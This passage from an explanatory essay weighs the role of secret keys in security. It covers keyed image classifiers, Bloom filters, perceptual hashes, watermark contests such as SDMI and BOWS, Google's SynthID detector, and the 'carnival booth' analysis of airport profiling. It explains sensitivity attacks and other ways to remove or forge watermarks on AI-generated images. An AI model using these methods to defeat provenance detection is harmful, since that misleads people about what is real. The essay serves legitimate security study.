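MaungMaung and colleagues kept some of the network's parameters secret as well as the key. Their new classifier labelled only 72 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly without an attack, but still got between 65 and 71 per cent right under attack. They intended it for an online service, but did not test it against the attack that had defeated the 2020 scheme by using access to the classifier's outputs.

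### A separate key for each device

If every device had its own key, an attacker who defeated one device would not necessarily defeat the others. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) tested this in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* by retraining an existing network for each key. They designed attacks on a network with one key and tried them on a network with another.

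| Method of retraining | Computing time per key | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 15 hours on four processors | 82–83% | 80–81% |
| A small set of added parameters | 20 hours on one processor | 80–81% | 1–52% |

Fully retrained networks protected one another, but the method that needed less computation failed, and MaungMaung and colleagues could not fully explain why. Full retraining takes 60 processor-hours per key. A manufacturer would need 60 million processor-hours, or about 6,800 years on one processor, to give each of a million phones its own key, and would need as many again to change all the keys. A computer can generate a million new 128-bit cipher keys in less than a second.

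Giving each device its own key suits self-driving cars better than detectors of illegal pictures. Someone who wants to fool other people's cars has to defeat many unknown keys, and practising on one car may not help. Someone who wants to evade a picture detector only has to defeat the one on their own phone, where they can practise without limit.

### When a secret key provably works

Researchers can prove that a key protects one kind of detector, the Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a list when a few false matches are acceptable. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. For each item on the list, several hash functions select positions in the row, and the filter sets those bits to 1. To check a new item, the filter uses the same functions to find its positions and reports a match if all those bits are 1. It never misses an item on the list, but other items can match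 by accident. With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, a list of a million items takes up 1.25 megabytes, and just under 1 per cent of items not on the list match.

That error rate assumes that nobody chooses items in order to cause mistakes. Moni Naor and Eylon Yogev studied attackers who do, in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014). Their attacker submits items one by one, choosing each after seeing the previous answers, and then has to name a new item $x^*$ that is not on the list but that the filter will accept. The filter is resilient if

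$$P(\text{filter accepts } x^*) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the owner has chosen. All those queries then leave the attacker no better off than someone who picks an item at random.

Naor and Yogev proved that, against attackers with realistic computing power, resilient filters that save a worthwhile amount of memory exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but every cipher with a short key depends on them. If none existed, an attacker could learn enough from the filter's answers to predict its mistakes.

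The construction for the other direction is short. Take any ordinary Bloom filter $B$ and a keyed permutation $F_k$, a function that turns each item into a different one in a way that looks random without the key $k$. The new filter is

$$B'(x) = B(F_k(x))$$

The owner applies $F_k$ to every item before storing it, and to every new item before checking it. The attacker can choose $x$ but can't influence $F_k(x)$, so each new item is an independent try with about an $\varepsilon$ chance of success. This adds one calculation of $F_k$ per query and requires enough memory for the key. The plan is much the same as that of Taran and colleagues' classifier, except that here $F_k$ removes all similarity between items.

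A detector of altered copies needs those traces. In the toy example, the hash of a recompressed copy was only 1.7 away from the original's. After a keyed permutation, the two hashes would be as far apart as random ones, typically about 200, so the filter would find only exact copies of a stored hash.

Storing every acceptable variation in advance is not practical either. PDQ's hashes have 256 bits, and with a threshold of 30 the number of hashes that match a single reference image is

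$$\sum_{i=0}^{30}\binom{256}{i} \approx 10^{39}$$

The keyed image classifiers compromised between these demands by limiting how much they scrambled pictures, so that a network could still recognise similarities between them. Attackers exploited those similarities.

### Comparing hashes correctly in public

Cryptographers have also found hashes that can measure similarity without a secret. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) constructs a function $h$ that shortens long strings of bits but still allows anyone to tell from $h(x_0)$ and $h(x_1)$ whether $x_0$ and $x_1$ differ in at least $t$ positions. The hash is robust, meaning that an attacker who knows the function completely before choosing both strings cannot find a pair for which the answer is wrong.

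A much simpler hash, the sum of the positions where a string has a 1, shows why this is difficult. The string 10110010 has 1s in positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, so its hash is 15. Changing the fourth bit to 0 lowers the hash to 11, and the difference of 4 shows which bit changed. But 00010000 and 10100000 both have the hash 4, although they differ in three places, and anyone who knows the rule can find more such pairs. Fleischhacker and colleagues based their function on lattice problems, which many cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. An attacker who could produce wrong answers could also solve one of those problems.

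Robust hashes of this kind are not yet available for every distance. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) presents one for a distance that adds up the differences between pixel values. It handles only an asymmetric version, in which the distance from one picture to another may differ from the distance back, and it prevents only one of the two possible kinds of error. The paper leaves to future research the square-root distance used in the toy example and in the tests of PhotoDNA. It also does not prove that the hash conceals the original picture, a property that would matter for abuse images.

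Even a perfect hash for one of these distances would not make a reliable detector, because the distances do not measure what people see. Darkening a photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels by 8 levels changes all one million pixels, but a viewer will hardly notice. If a face covering 100 × 100 pixels of the original is replaced instead, at most 10,000 pixels change, but the picture now shows somebody else. A hash that counts changed pixels will correctly measure the picture with the new face as at least 100 times closer to the original than the darkened one.

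An owner could compute a perceptual hash and then apply the robust hash to it. The cryptographic proof would rule out cheating in the comparison, but it would not cover the perceptual hash. An evader could still alter a picture until that hash changed, as Jain and colleagues did for PDQ with all 10,000 of their pictures.

### Perceptual hashes with a key

Perceptual hashes with a secret key built into them are older than PhotoDNA. In 2000 Ramarathnam Venkatesan of Microsoft and three colleagues published *Robust image hashing*. Their method separates a picture into layers of coarse and fine detail and uses a secret key to divide each layer into random rectangles. The hash summarises the brightness or variation in each rectangle, and the key also adds some randomness to the rounding. In the same year Fridrich and Goljan described a hash that used a key to generate random patterns and recorded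 how strongly each part of a picture resembled each pattern.

Like the secret cuts in the toy hash, these keys make forgery harder but do not help against edits that change the hash under every key. They also prevent an evader from testing edits in private.

The key may also become easier to work out the more it is used. Suppose a hash shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels and computes each of its numbers as a weighted sum of the 4,096 brightness values, using secret weights. Someone with 4,096 suitable pictures and their exact hashes has 4,096 equations for the 4,096 unknown weights behind each number, and can solve them with school algebra. Rounding the hash makes this harder, but each picture and its hash still reveal something about the key. In 2007 Yinian Mao and Min Wu analysed the problem using Shannon's unicity distance, the amount of material an attacker needs before only one key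 fits, and concluded that an owner cannot safely keep using the same key for an unlimited number of pictures. A service that releases only verdicts reveals less, though watermark keys can be vulnerable even then.

### One key for many companies

Fingerprints made with different keys cannot be compared, so organisations that share a reference list would also have to share a key. More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the key in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be

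$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 78\%$$

The real risk may be higher or lower, but it grows with every organisation that joins. If one of them leaks the key, the others might not find out for years. A new key would also require a new list, and all users would have to switch together or run both lists for a while.

Alternatively, each company could have its own key and its own version of the list. The 2008 requirements for PhotoDNA allowed two milliseconds per image. At that speed, one machine would take about 33 minutes to process a list of a million images, and three and a half days to do it for 150 companies. A leak would affect only one company, which could have a new list the same day.

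Separate keys would make it harder for companies to work together. A company that found a new image could no longer send its fingerprint to the others, because the fingerprint would be meaningless under their keys. It would have to send the image itself to an organisation that may legally hold it and wait for that organisation to produce 150 fingerprints. This might work for child abuse material, which American companies already report to NCMEC. It would be harder for terrorist propaganda, for which companies have relied on exchanging hashes directly. A secret key would not work at all for a hash that runs on users' phones, since the phone would need the key to calculate the hash, and its owner could extract it.

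## Watermark detectors: a secret key that can be probed

A digital watermark is a change to a picture, recording or text that people don't notice but a detector can find. The music industry tried to use watermarks to control copying, and AI companies now use them to label their models' output. Many watermarking systems have a secret key, which PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash lack. The key makes it hard to read a mark or add a false one. It gives less protection against removal, which is how an attacker evades the detector.

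### A watermark on eight pixels

The simplest watermark detector compares a picture with a secret pattern. The key generates the pattern, a random series of signs $w_1, \dots, w_n$, half of them $+1$ and half $-1$. To mark a row of pixels with brightness $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the owner adds a small multiple $\alpha$ of the pattern, which gives $y_i = x_i + \alpha w_i$. The detector then calculates the correlation

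$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i w_i$$

and reports a mark if $c$ is above a threshold $T$. Marking raises the correlation by exactly $\alpha$, because every $w_i^2$ is 1.

Suppose the pattern for eight pixels is $+,-,-,+,+,-,+,-$, with $\alpha = 2$ and $T = 1$.

| Row of pixels | Brightness | Correlation | Mark found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 101, 103, 102, 99, 98, 101, 102 | −0.25 | No |
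| Marked | 102, 99, 101, 104, 101, 96, 103, 100 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Marked, then attacked with a partly wrong guess at the pattern | 104, 97, 103, 102, 99, 98, 101, 102 | 0.75 | No |

A real detector needs many more pixels, because a short unmarked row can easily exceed the threshold by chance. An unmarked picture of 512 × 512 pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 levels usually has a correlation within 0.2 of zero. Marking the picture by changing every pixel by one level raises the correlation by 1, far outside that range.

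### An approximate key is enough

The attacker in the table guessed six of the eight signs correctly and subtracted twice the guessed pattern from the marked row. Despite the two wrong signs, the correlation fell below the threshold. Decrypting with a cipher key that had two wrong bits would have produced gibberish. *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (Cox, Doërr and Furon, 2006) argues that this difference makes the usual comparison between the two kinds of key misleading.

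They cite practical studies of this type of watermark, in which an attacker could remove the mark and keep good visual quality with a guess that had a correlation of 0.4 with the true pattern. That means getting 70 per cent of the signs right. For a pattern of $n$ signs, the chance that a random guess is good enough is roughly

$$P \approx 2^{-0.12n}$$

A pattern of 256 signs therefore resists guessing about as well as a 31-bit key, which is slightly shorter than TEA1's. A pattern of about 1,070 signs would match a 128-bit key, and a picture has room for far more than that, so blind guessing is a less serious danger than an attacker who starts with a poor estimate and improves it, as with some of the keyed image classifiers. Cox and colleagues add that marked content leaks information about the key. If an owner puts the same pattern on thousands of pictures, the pattern is the one thing they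 all share.

Cryptography can still protect the message in a watermark. If the owner encrypts the message before embedding it, outsiders can't read it or write a valid message of their own. But encryption doesn't stop them from removing the watermark, just as it doesn't stop an enemy from jamming a radio message. Cox and colleagues therefore treat watermarking as communication over an unreliable channel, to which designers can add cryptography as a separate layer.

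*Why Watermarking is Nonsense* objects more broadly that most published watermarks protect only versions close to the marked object, when they would have to protect every version that somebody might still value. A pirate doesn't mind if a copied song differs measurably from the original, as long as people still want to listen to it.

### What a verdict reveals

An attacker can use a detector's verdicts to improve an estimate of the pattern. The attacked row has a correlation of 0.75, just below the threshold of 1. Making one pixel 4 levels brighter raises the correlation to 1.25 if the secret sign for that pixel is $+$, and lowers it to 0.25 if the sign is $-$. The detector outputs only "mark" in the first case and "no mark" in the second, which is enough to reveal that pixel's sign.

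Watermark researchers call such methods sensitivity attacks. The attacker searches for the boundary where the detector's answer changes, as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters. Carlini and colleagues' test for a secret is that queries should reveal nothing about it. The key of a simple watermark therefore fails the test, even when its owner chose it at random and can replace it.

### Three weeks with four hidden watermarks

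The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, wanted music players to check recordings for a watermark before accepting them. From 15 September to 8 October 2000, it invited the public to break four watermarks and two other protections. It did not explain how the watermarks worked or release any detector software.

For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark, and a different song only with the mark. They had to remove the mark from the second song without making it sound different. An online service told them whether each attempt had passed, so they had verdict access plus one example of what marking does to a song.

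A team from Princeton, Rice and elsewhere, including Ed Felten, beat all four watermarks, and the service confirmed each success. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues, 2001) reports that one successful attack required little information about the watermark's design. The team also worked out enough of that design to search patent records, where they found a published patent, apparently the developer's own, that appeared to describe the method SDMI was keeping secret.

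The result of four out of four is less clear than it seems, because people disagreed about whether the attacks had damaged the sound. Two attacks defeated one of the watermarks and passed SDMI's listening tests. Craver and colleagues were confident that they could have refined their other attacks with more marked music to study. The matching pair of songs also helped them, but they point out that a real pirate would have known more than the contestants did and would have had longer than three weeks.

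Another of the protections, like TEA1, had a short secret. It added a quiet extra track to each CD to show that the disc was genuine, and the team found that the track seemed to contain only 16 bits of information, repeated five times. That allows 65,536 possible tracks, few enough for someone with a working player to try them all. The team could not confirm this because SDMI's test service for that protection was faulty.

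Contestants had to sign a confidentiality agreement to receive any prize money, so the team gave up the money to publish. In April 2001 the SDMI Foundation's lawyer warned Felten that publication could expose the researchers to action under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. The researchers withdrew the paper from a workshop in Pittsburgh and, as IT World Canada reported, presented it at the USENIX Security conference later that year. The threat delayed a warning to the watermarks' future users but would not have stopped a pirate who had found the same weaknesses.

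### BOWS: the same watermark, first secret and then public

SDMI never published its designs during the challenge, so the results cannot show how much difference publication would have made. ECRYPT, a European network of cryptology researchers, tried to measure this in a later contest, Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS). In the first phase, from December 2005 to March 2006, contestants did not know the algorithm. The organisers then revealed it and kept the contest open for another three months.

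Contestants had to remove the mark from three 512 × 512 pixel greyscale pictures. After each upload, the server reported whether it still detected the mark and how much the picture had changed. The contest allowed a typical change of up to about 8 brightness levels per pixel. Mauro Barni and A. Piva give the results in ECRYPT's *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge (2nd WaCha)* (2007). The table shows their quality scores in brightness levels, converted from decibels.

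| | Algorithm secret | Algorithm public |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses taking part | More than 300 | More than 100 |
| Uploads | 72,074 | 721,734 |
| Uploads that removed a mark | 10,034 (13.9%) | 20,666 (2.9%) |
| People who removed all three marks | 10 | 17 |
| Typical change per pixel in the best result | 2.8 levels | 0.3 levels |
| The same, without Andreas Westfeld | 2.8 levels | 3.7 levels |

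Westfeld, of the Technical University of Dresden, made nearly all of the improvement after the algorithm became public. He relied on a sensitivity attack with a very large number of uploads, and said that knowing the algorithm had mainly saved him time. A group at the University of Vigo achieved similar quality without using the algorithm at all. A sensitivity attack tests pictures on both sides of the detection boundary, so many uploads are bound to fail, and the lower success rate in the second phase is therefore not evidence that publication made the watermark harder to break.

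Barni and Piva conclude that knowing the algorithm considerably reduces the work of removing a mark but probably does little to improve the quality of the attacked picture. Without that knowledge, removing the mark from a single picture with very little visible change could take weeks. They consider knowledge of the algorithm essential for finding the secret key, which would let an attacker read and forge marks.

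These conclusions are reasonable, but BOWS was not a controlled experiment. Different people took part in the two phases, and many in the second group could learn from the first. The organisers also raised the daily upload limit from 30 pictures per address to 5,000 so that people could try sensitivity attacks. Under the lower limit, contestants removed the mark from only one of the three pictures, and most of the complete successes came in the last few days of the phase. Contestants had also had more time by then, but the limit on queries seems to have mattered at least as much as the secrecy of the algorithm.

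Two of the algorithm's three designers were Cox and Doërr, who argued in the same year that cryptography has no solution for unauthorised removal.

### What Google publishes about SynthID

Google introduced SynthID in 2023 to mark content from its AI models. For pictures, one neural network adds a faint mark after the AI model has generated the image, and another looks for the mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) gives the general design, the training objective, a list of threats and some test results. Google does not publish the trained networks, and it controls access to the secrets used in the hidden message. It has been more open with its text-watermarking tool, which it released as open source, according to Digital Trends' *Google’s AI detection tool is now available for anyone to try*.

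Gowal and colleagues list two main aims for an attacker, which are to remove a mark from an AI picture and to forge one on a picture that should not have it. An attacker might also try to copy the networks, extract the keys or alter the hidden message. They say that having the same picture with and without the mark makes attacks much easier, as it did for the SDMI contestants. Google can keep such pairs to itself when it marks only its own output, but a company that runs SynthID on its own pictures has both versions.

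Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. They tried to defend SynthID against stronger attackers than they expected, so that attacks without inside knowledge would be too expensive to carry out on a large scale. They do not expect removing the watermark to stay difficult if the networks become public. SynthID's security therefore depends partly on keeping the networks' parameters secret, and parameters are much harder to replace than a key.

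Google can update the detecting network at any time, but changing the marking network affects only new pictures. Billions of older pictures keep their old marks, so Google must keep detecting every version it has used. If attackers learn to forge an old mark, Google must either accept the forgeries or stop recognising the genuine pictures that carry it.

The paper's results are for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. The researchers applied 30 ordinary edits, such as cropping and compression, to 10,000 photographs. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly report about one unmarked picture in 1,000 as marked after the harshest edits.

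| Marks found | SynthID-O | Best of the other published systems |
|---|---|---|
| Edits of random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Harshest edits | 99.72% | 83.37% |

These are Google's own measurements, and they cover accidental damage. Gowal and colleagues say their internal tests included attempts to remove or forge a mark, but the paper's results give no success rates for these attempts.

Outsiders would find even the test of ordinary edits hard to repeat on the public detector. Applying 30 edits to each of 10,000 photographs produces 300,000 pictures to check. Wprost's *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector*, a Polish news report, gives the limit as about ten checks per user per day. At that rate, one person would need about 82 years to check them all. Google could allow approved researchers many more checks, as Microsoft could have done with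 PhotoDNA.

### Who should be able to use the detector

In 2021 Claire Leibowicz, Sean McGregor and Aviv Ovadya described a "detection dilemma" for tools that recognise AI-generated media. Wider access helps more people check what they see but also makes the tools easier to evade. They did not think any single policy would suit every case.

Google has widened access in stages. In 2025 it gave early testers a website that also highlighted the parts of a picture most likely to contain the mark, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025), in *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, named the waiting list as a drawback of the tool. Google then let anyone check pictures through its Gemini app, and later through its search engine and browser. On 7 October 2026 it opened the website to everyone. According to Google DeepMind's *Google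 SynthID*, the site recognises pictures, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

The new website makes probing harder in some ways. Wprost describes the result as a plain "detected" or "not detected", and reports that Google said the daily limit is meant to hinder people testing ways to remove marks. An attacker would need about 500 accounts to make as many queries as one BOWS contestant could under the higher limit. Sensitivity attacks also work on one picture at a time, so the limit makes it hard to clean large numbers of pictures. But the app, search engine and browser together handle more than a million checks a day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*. If any of these allows many more queries than the website, the website's limit will do little to stop attackers.

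The harm from open access also depends on what an attacker wants. A public detector gives little extra help to someone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph, because that person can use a model that adds no SynthID mark instead of spending weeks removing one. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* reports the website's warning that it is "not a general AI detector". The detector is more useful to someone who wants to discredit a real photograph by adding a mark, because that person needs to know that the detector will accept the forgery.

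Gowal and colleagues propose a defence against forgery that does not depend on limiting access. Google could store a fingerprint of every picture it generates and accept a mark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. The fingerprints take up storage, and false matches become more common as the collection grows, as they do with long reference lists for PhotoDNA and PDQ.

A positive result can mislead even without an attack. It indicates that Google's AI made or edited the file, so a real photograph retouched with Google's tools can get the same label as a wholly AI-generated image.

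### Watermarks that anyone can check

A watermark with a public key would let people check content without asking the company that marked it. It could use a digital signature, which the company creates with a private key and anyone can verify with the matching public key. Knowing the public key does not help anyone create a new signature. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues designed such a watermark for text. Their method samples continuations from the language model until a public hash of the words gives the next bit of the signature.

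Because the detector contains no secret, its owner can publish it and has no reason to limit queries. People can also check private pictures on their own computers instead of uploading them. Gowal and colleagues want to use signatures in future but say that this will require longer hidden messages. SynthID-O can hide 136 bits in a picture, but an Ed25519 signature, a common type, takes 512.

All 512 bits would also have to arrive intact. In Google's tests, the detector read 99.59 per cent of the hidden bits correctly after edits of random strength. If errors were independent, the share of pictures with a complete signature would be

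$$0.9959^{512} \approx 12\%$$

Errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged pictures, so the real share would be higher. Error-correcting codes could repair much of the damage, but they would make the message longer still.

A signature must also be tied to a particular picture, or a forger could copy it from an AI picture to a photograph. A signature of the exact pixels would fail after any compression, so Cox and colleagues suggest signing a description of the content that survives ordinary edits. This description is essentially a perceptual hash. The signature prevents an attacker from inventing a new message, but if the hash is weak enough that the attacker can make another picture match it, they can still move the signature to that picture.

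An evader may still be able to remove a watermark even if its signature is perfect. Cox and colleagues described a mark that anyone can read but nobody can remove as "almost a holy grail", and in 2006 they knew of no practical method and no proof that one could exist. Earlier designs used different keys for marking and detecting, but anyone with the detection key could still remove the mark with little visible damage. A public detector also lets an evader run unlimited tests in private, which Google's daily limit is meant to prevent.

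Companies can combine a public signature with a secret watermark. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches signed information about a file's origin that anyone can verify. This information is difficult to forge but easy to delete, and websites often remove it by accident. Search Engine Journal reports that Google has added C2PA checks to Gemini alongside SynthID. The signed information gives readers evidence that doesn't depend on a secret detector, and the watermark may still be in the file if that information has been removed.

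## Airport passenger screening: when a secret rule helps

Passengers at an airport checkpoint can see whether guards select them for an extra search, so the checkpoint reveals its verdicts, much as a public watermark detector does. From 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a secret profile to select some passengers for closer checks. In 2002 two MIT students argued that a terrorist group could evade the profile without learning what was in it, and that random selection would work better. Their argument is a good test for general theories of when secrecy improves security.

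### How CAPPS chose passengers

The Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System, or CAPPS, compared information about ticket purchases with a profile of past terrorists and gave each passenger a score. It flagged the passengers with the highest scores on each flight and a few others at random. The government kept the profile secret, arguing that criminals who knew it could easily defeat the system.

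Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, pieced together this description from news reports, congressional records and interviews with airport staff, so some of it is guesswork. They estimated that 2 to 8 per cent of passengers were flagged in total.

At first a flag affected only checked luggage, which staff put through an explosives scanner. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it could also lead to questioning, a body search or an inspection of hand luggage. Passengers could hardly miss these checks. Even before the change, the Microsoft software designer Charles Simonyi had worked out that he was on some kind of list, because staff unpacked his bags on trip after trip.

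### The carnival booth

Chakrabarti and Strauss imagined a group that sends its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, to see which of them the profile selects for a search. A member it repeatedly passes over then carries out the attack. The group learns how the profile treats that member without ever learning its rule.

The group can see whether the screening system flags a passenger for the price of a plane ticket. A passenger carrying nothing prohibited risks only a delay, whereas someone who tests PhotoDNA has to upload an illegal image.

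Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8 per cent of passengers thoroughly. It can choose all of them at random, or it can choose 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random. A group that has found a member whom the profile ignores has to worry only about the random 2 per cent. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75 per cent of the time and ordinary screening 25 per cent of the time. If the chance of a thorough search is $s$, the chance of arrest is

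$$0.75s + 0.25(1-s) = 0.25 + 0.5s$$

| | All selected at random | Profile plus random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers selected by profile | 0% | 6% |
| Passengers selected at random | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of a thorough search on the decisive day | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of arrest | 29% | 26% |

Chakrabarti and Strauss call this a difference of four percentage points, but their figures give three. Improving ordinary screening makes a much larger difference. If ordinary screening caught 40 per cent of armed attackers, the chance of arrest with random selection would rise from 29 to 42.8 per cent.

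The 2 per cent figure assumes that the group is certain the profile will not flag its member. In practice a passenger's score might vary from flight to flight, so Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated groups that stopped testing after a limited number of trips. They did not know the real scores, so they tried several possible distributions. In all of them the profile did worse than random selection after a handful of unflagged trips, even when it separated terrorists from other passengers well.

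### How much the argument proves

Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that any system of this type is bound to be less secure than random selection. That is too strong, because the profile does worse only against attackers who test it. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, give the chance that an attacker who has not tested the system faces a thorough search as

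$$C + (1-C)r$$

where $C$ is the chance that the profile flags the attacker and $r$ is the share of other passengers selected at random. If $C$ is 60 per cent and $r$ is 2 per cent, the result is about 61 per cent. Random selection gives 8 per cent. If a share $q$ of attackers have tested the system successfully, the two methods produce the same average when

$$0.02q + 0.608(1-q) = 0.08$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.90$, so on these figures the profile leads to more searches of attackers unless about nine in ten of them test it first. A profile with a lower $C$ has a smaller advantage, and the attackers who prepare most carefully may also be the most dangerous.

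The evidence from 11 September is mixed. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite *Newsweek* reports that the hijackers had practised by taking the same flights, and they conclude that terrorists had already used the carnival booth method. But they also report that CAPPS failed to flag the luggage of 10 of the 19 hijackers. It therefore flagged nine, or 47 per cent, which is about six times the share expected if 8 per cent of passengers were selected at random. If the hijackers were trying to find members whom CAPPS ignored, they did not do it well. The flags did not stop them because a flag only sent a passenger's checked bags to an explosives scanner. Martonosi and Barnett add that even passengers who received extra screening at the time were not checked for the box cutters that the hijackers carried.

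Martonosi and Barnett also question two assumptions behind the carnival booth. It needs many members whose scores are unrelated, but intelligence agencies might notice links between them. It also assumes that a discouraging test won't make attackers give up. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60 per cent chance of being rated high-risk by the profile. He would succeed 15 per cent of the time against a thorough search and 80 per cent against ordinary screening. He will attack only if he thinks his chance of success is at least 25 per cent.

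Without a test, the attacker's chance of success is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 41$ per cent, so he attacks. With a test, he gives up if the guards search him, and his overall chance falls to $0.4 \times 0.8 = 32$ per cent.

The result depends on how cautious the attacker is. The same figures give the following chances for other levels of caution:

| Lowest chance of success the attacker will accept | Successful attack without a test | Successful attack after a test |
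|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| Between 15% and 41% | 41% | 32% |
| Between 41% and 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

A very cautious attacker would not attack without the test, so in that case testing makes an attack more likely. Adding a second member also reverses the result of the original example. The chance that the profile does not flag at least one of two unrelated members is $1 - 0.6^2 = 64$ per cent, which raises the chance of a successful attack to 51 per cent.

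### Random selection instead of a secret rule

An airport that selects passengers at random can publish its method and even the percentage it searches. The only secret is the result of each draw, which nobody can leak because it does not exist until the passenger arrives. If the airport searches 8 per cent of passengers, someone searched on Monday still has an 8 per cent chance of being searched on Tuesday, so a group learns nothing useful by sending people through to test the system, however many it sends.

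Random selection must happen late enough that passengers cannot learn the result in advance. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* responds to a news report that passengers could read from the bar code on their boarding pass whether they would get a full or a limited check. It suggests rolling a pair of dice at the checkpoint. Using three of the 36 possible results to trigger a full check would select 8.3 per cent of passengers.

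Random selection wastes most of its searches on people nobody has reason to suspect. Security staff can reduce this waste by making some choices more likely than others while keeping each one unpredictable. Los Angeles International Airport did this in 2007 with patrols and road checkpoints, using a program called ARMOR from the University of Southern California. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Randomness at Airport Security* (2007) pointed out that computer scientists had long used randomness to reduce an adversary's success to chance.

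An airport can also keep using a profile but hide from passengers whether they were flagged. Chakrabarti and Strauss proposed sending flagged bags through a slower, more detailed scanner out of the passenger's sight. For passengers, they suggested a metal detector with a built-in X-ray scanner that an officer could discreetly switch on. Apple's matching protocol similarly kept the phone from determining whether a photograph matched.

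### Swire's conditions for useful secrecy

Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, wrote *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) to explain why cryptographers distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. He separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
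|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

Swire had developed the idea behind the model in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but if that person survives or has friends watching, later trespassers will walk round it. If the owner instead fills in old pits and digs new ones at unpredictable times, every trespasser is in the same position as the first, and random selection puts every passenger in that position too.

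The 2004 model has five variables, and CAPPS scores differently on each:

| Variable | CAPPS |
|---|---|
| How well hiding stops a first attack | Fairly well, because a newcomer cannot tell whether the profile will flag them |
| How many attacks follow | Few real attacks, but many possible test trips |
| How much attackers learn each time | A lot, if they can see the extra search |
| How much they share | A lot within a group, but the result applies to only one person |
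| How easily defenders can change the defence | Probably not easily, since the Justice Department inspected the profile only periodically |

Sharing discovered weaknesses was less of a threat to CAPPS than to software. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program can publish it for everyone to use, whereas a traveller whom CAPPS did not flag learned only how it treated that traveller. CAPPS could therefore fail against one group that patiently probed it and still work against others.

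The last variable could have made a large difference. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the FAA has replaced the profile since the group's test trips, and that the new profile flags the chosen member 60 per cent of the time. With the 2 per cent random selection, the chance of a thorough search becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.608 \approx 7.9\%$$

That is almost as high as with purely random selection. But the calculation assumes that the new profile is unrelated to the old one. Two profiles of terrorists would probably share many criteria, just as a retrained classifier keeps some of its old weaknesses.

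Swire ranked his variables as high or low and gave no numbers. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought the amount an attacker learns was harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and warned that a defender who underestimates it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that estimating it was often hard. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this is not true when the program is on someone else's computer and the attacker has only occasional access to it. A checkpoint is also on someone else's premises, but the FAA could hardly limit how often an attacker went through it.

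### Anderson's tie between attackers and defenders

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, concluded in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under fairly standard assumptions, publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally.

The assumptions come from the theory of reliability growth, which describes how a program improves as testers find and fix its flaws. Suppose that a person searching for flaws finds flaw $i$ at an average rate $\theta_i$. It survives testing for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\theta_i t}$. In a large program with many flaws, from obvious to very obscure, an attacker who starts searching after the testers have finished will find new flaws at a rate of about

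$$\sum_i \theta_i e^{-\theta_i t} \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

where $K$ depends on the program. Twice as much testing therefore halves the attacker's rate of discovery.

Now suppose that publication makes every flaw $\lambda$ times easier to find, for testers and attackers alike. The rate becomes

$$\sum_i \lambda\theta_i e^{-\lambda\theta_i t} \approx \lambda \cdot \frac{K}{\lambda t} = \frac{K}{t}$$

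Attackers search faster, but the testers have left them fewer flaws to find, and the two effects cancel out.

Anderson's (2005) chapter *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* answered people who took the theorem to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. If publication speeds up attackers by $\lambda_A$ and defenders by $\lambda_D$, it multiplies the attackers' rate of discovery by $\lambda_A/\lambda_D$, so open and closed systems can differ when the two factors do. A public competition like the one for AES attracts many people who report what they find, which favours the defenders. If nobody reports flaws, or if the owner cannot repair them, publication favours the attackers.

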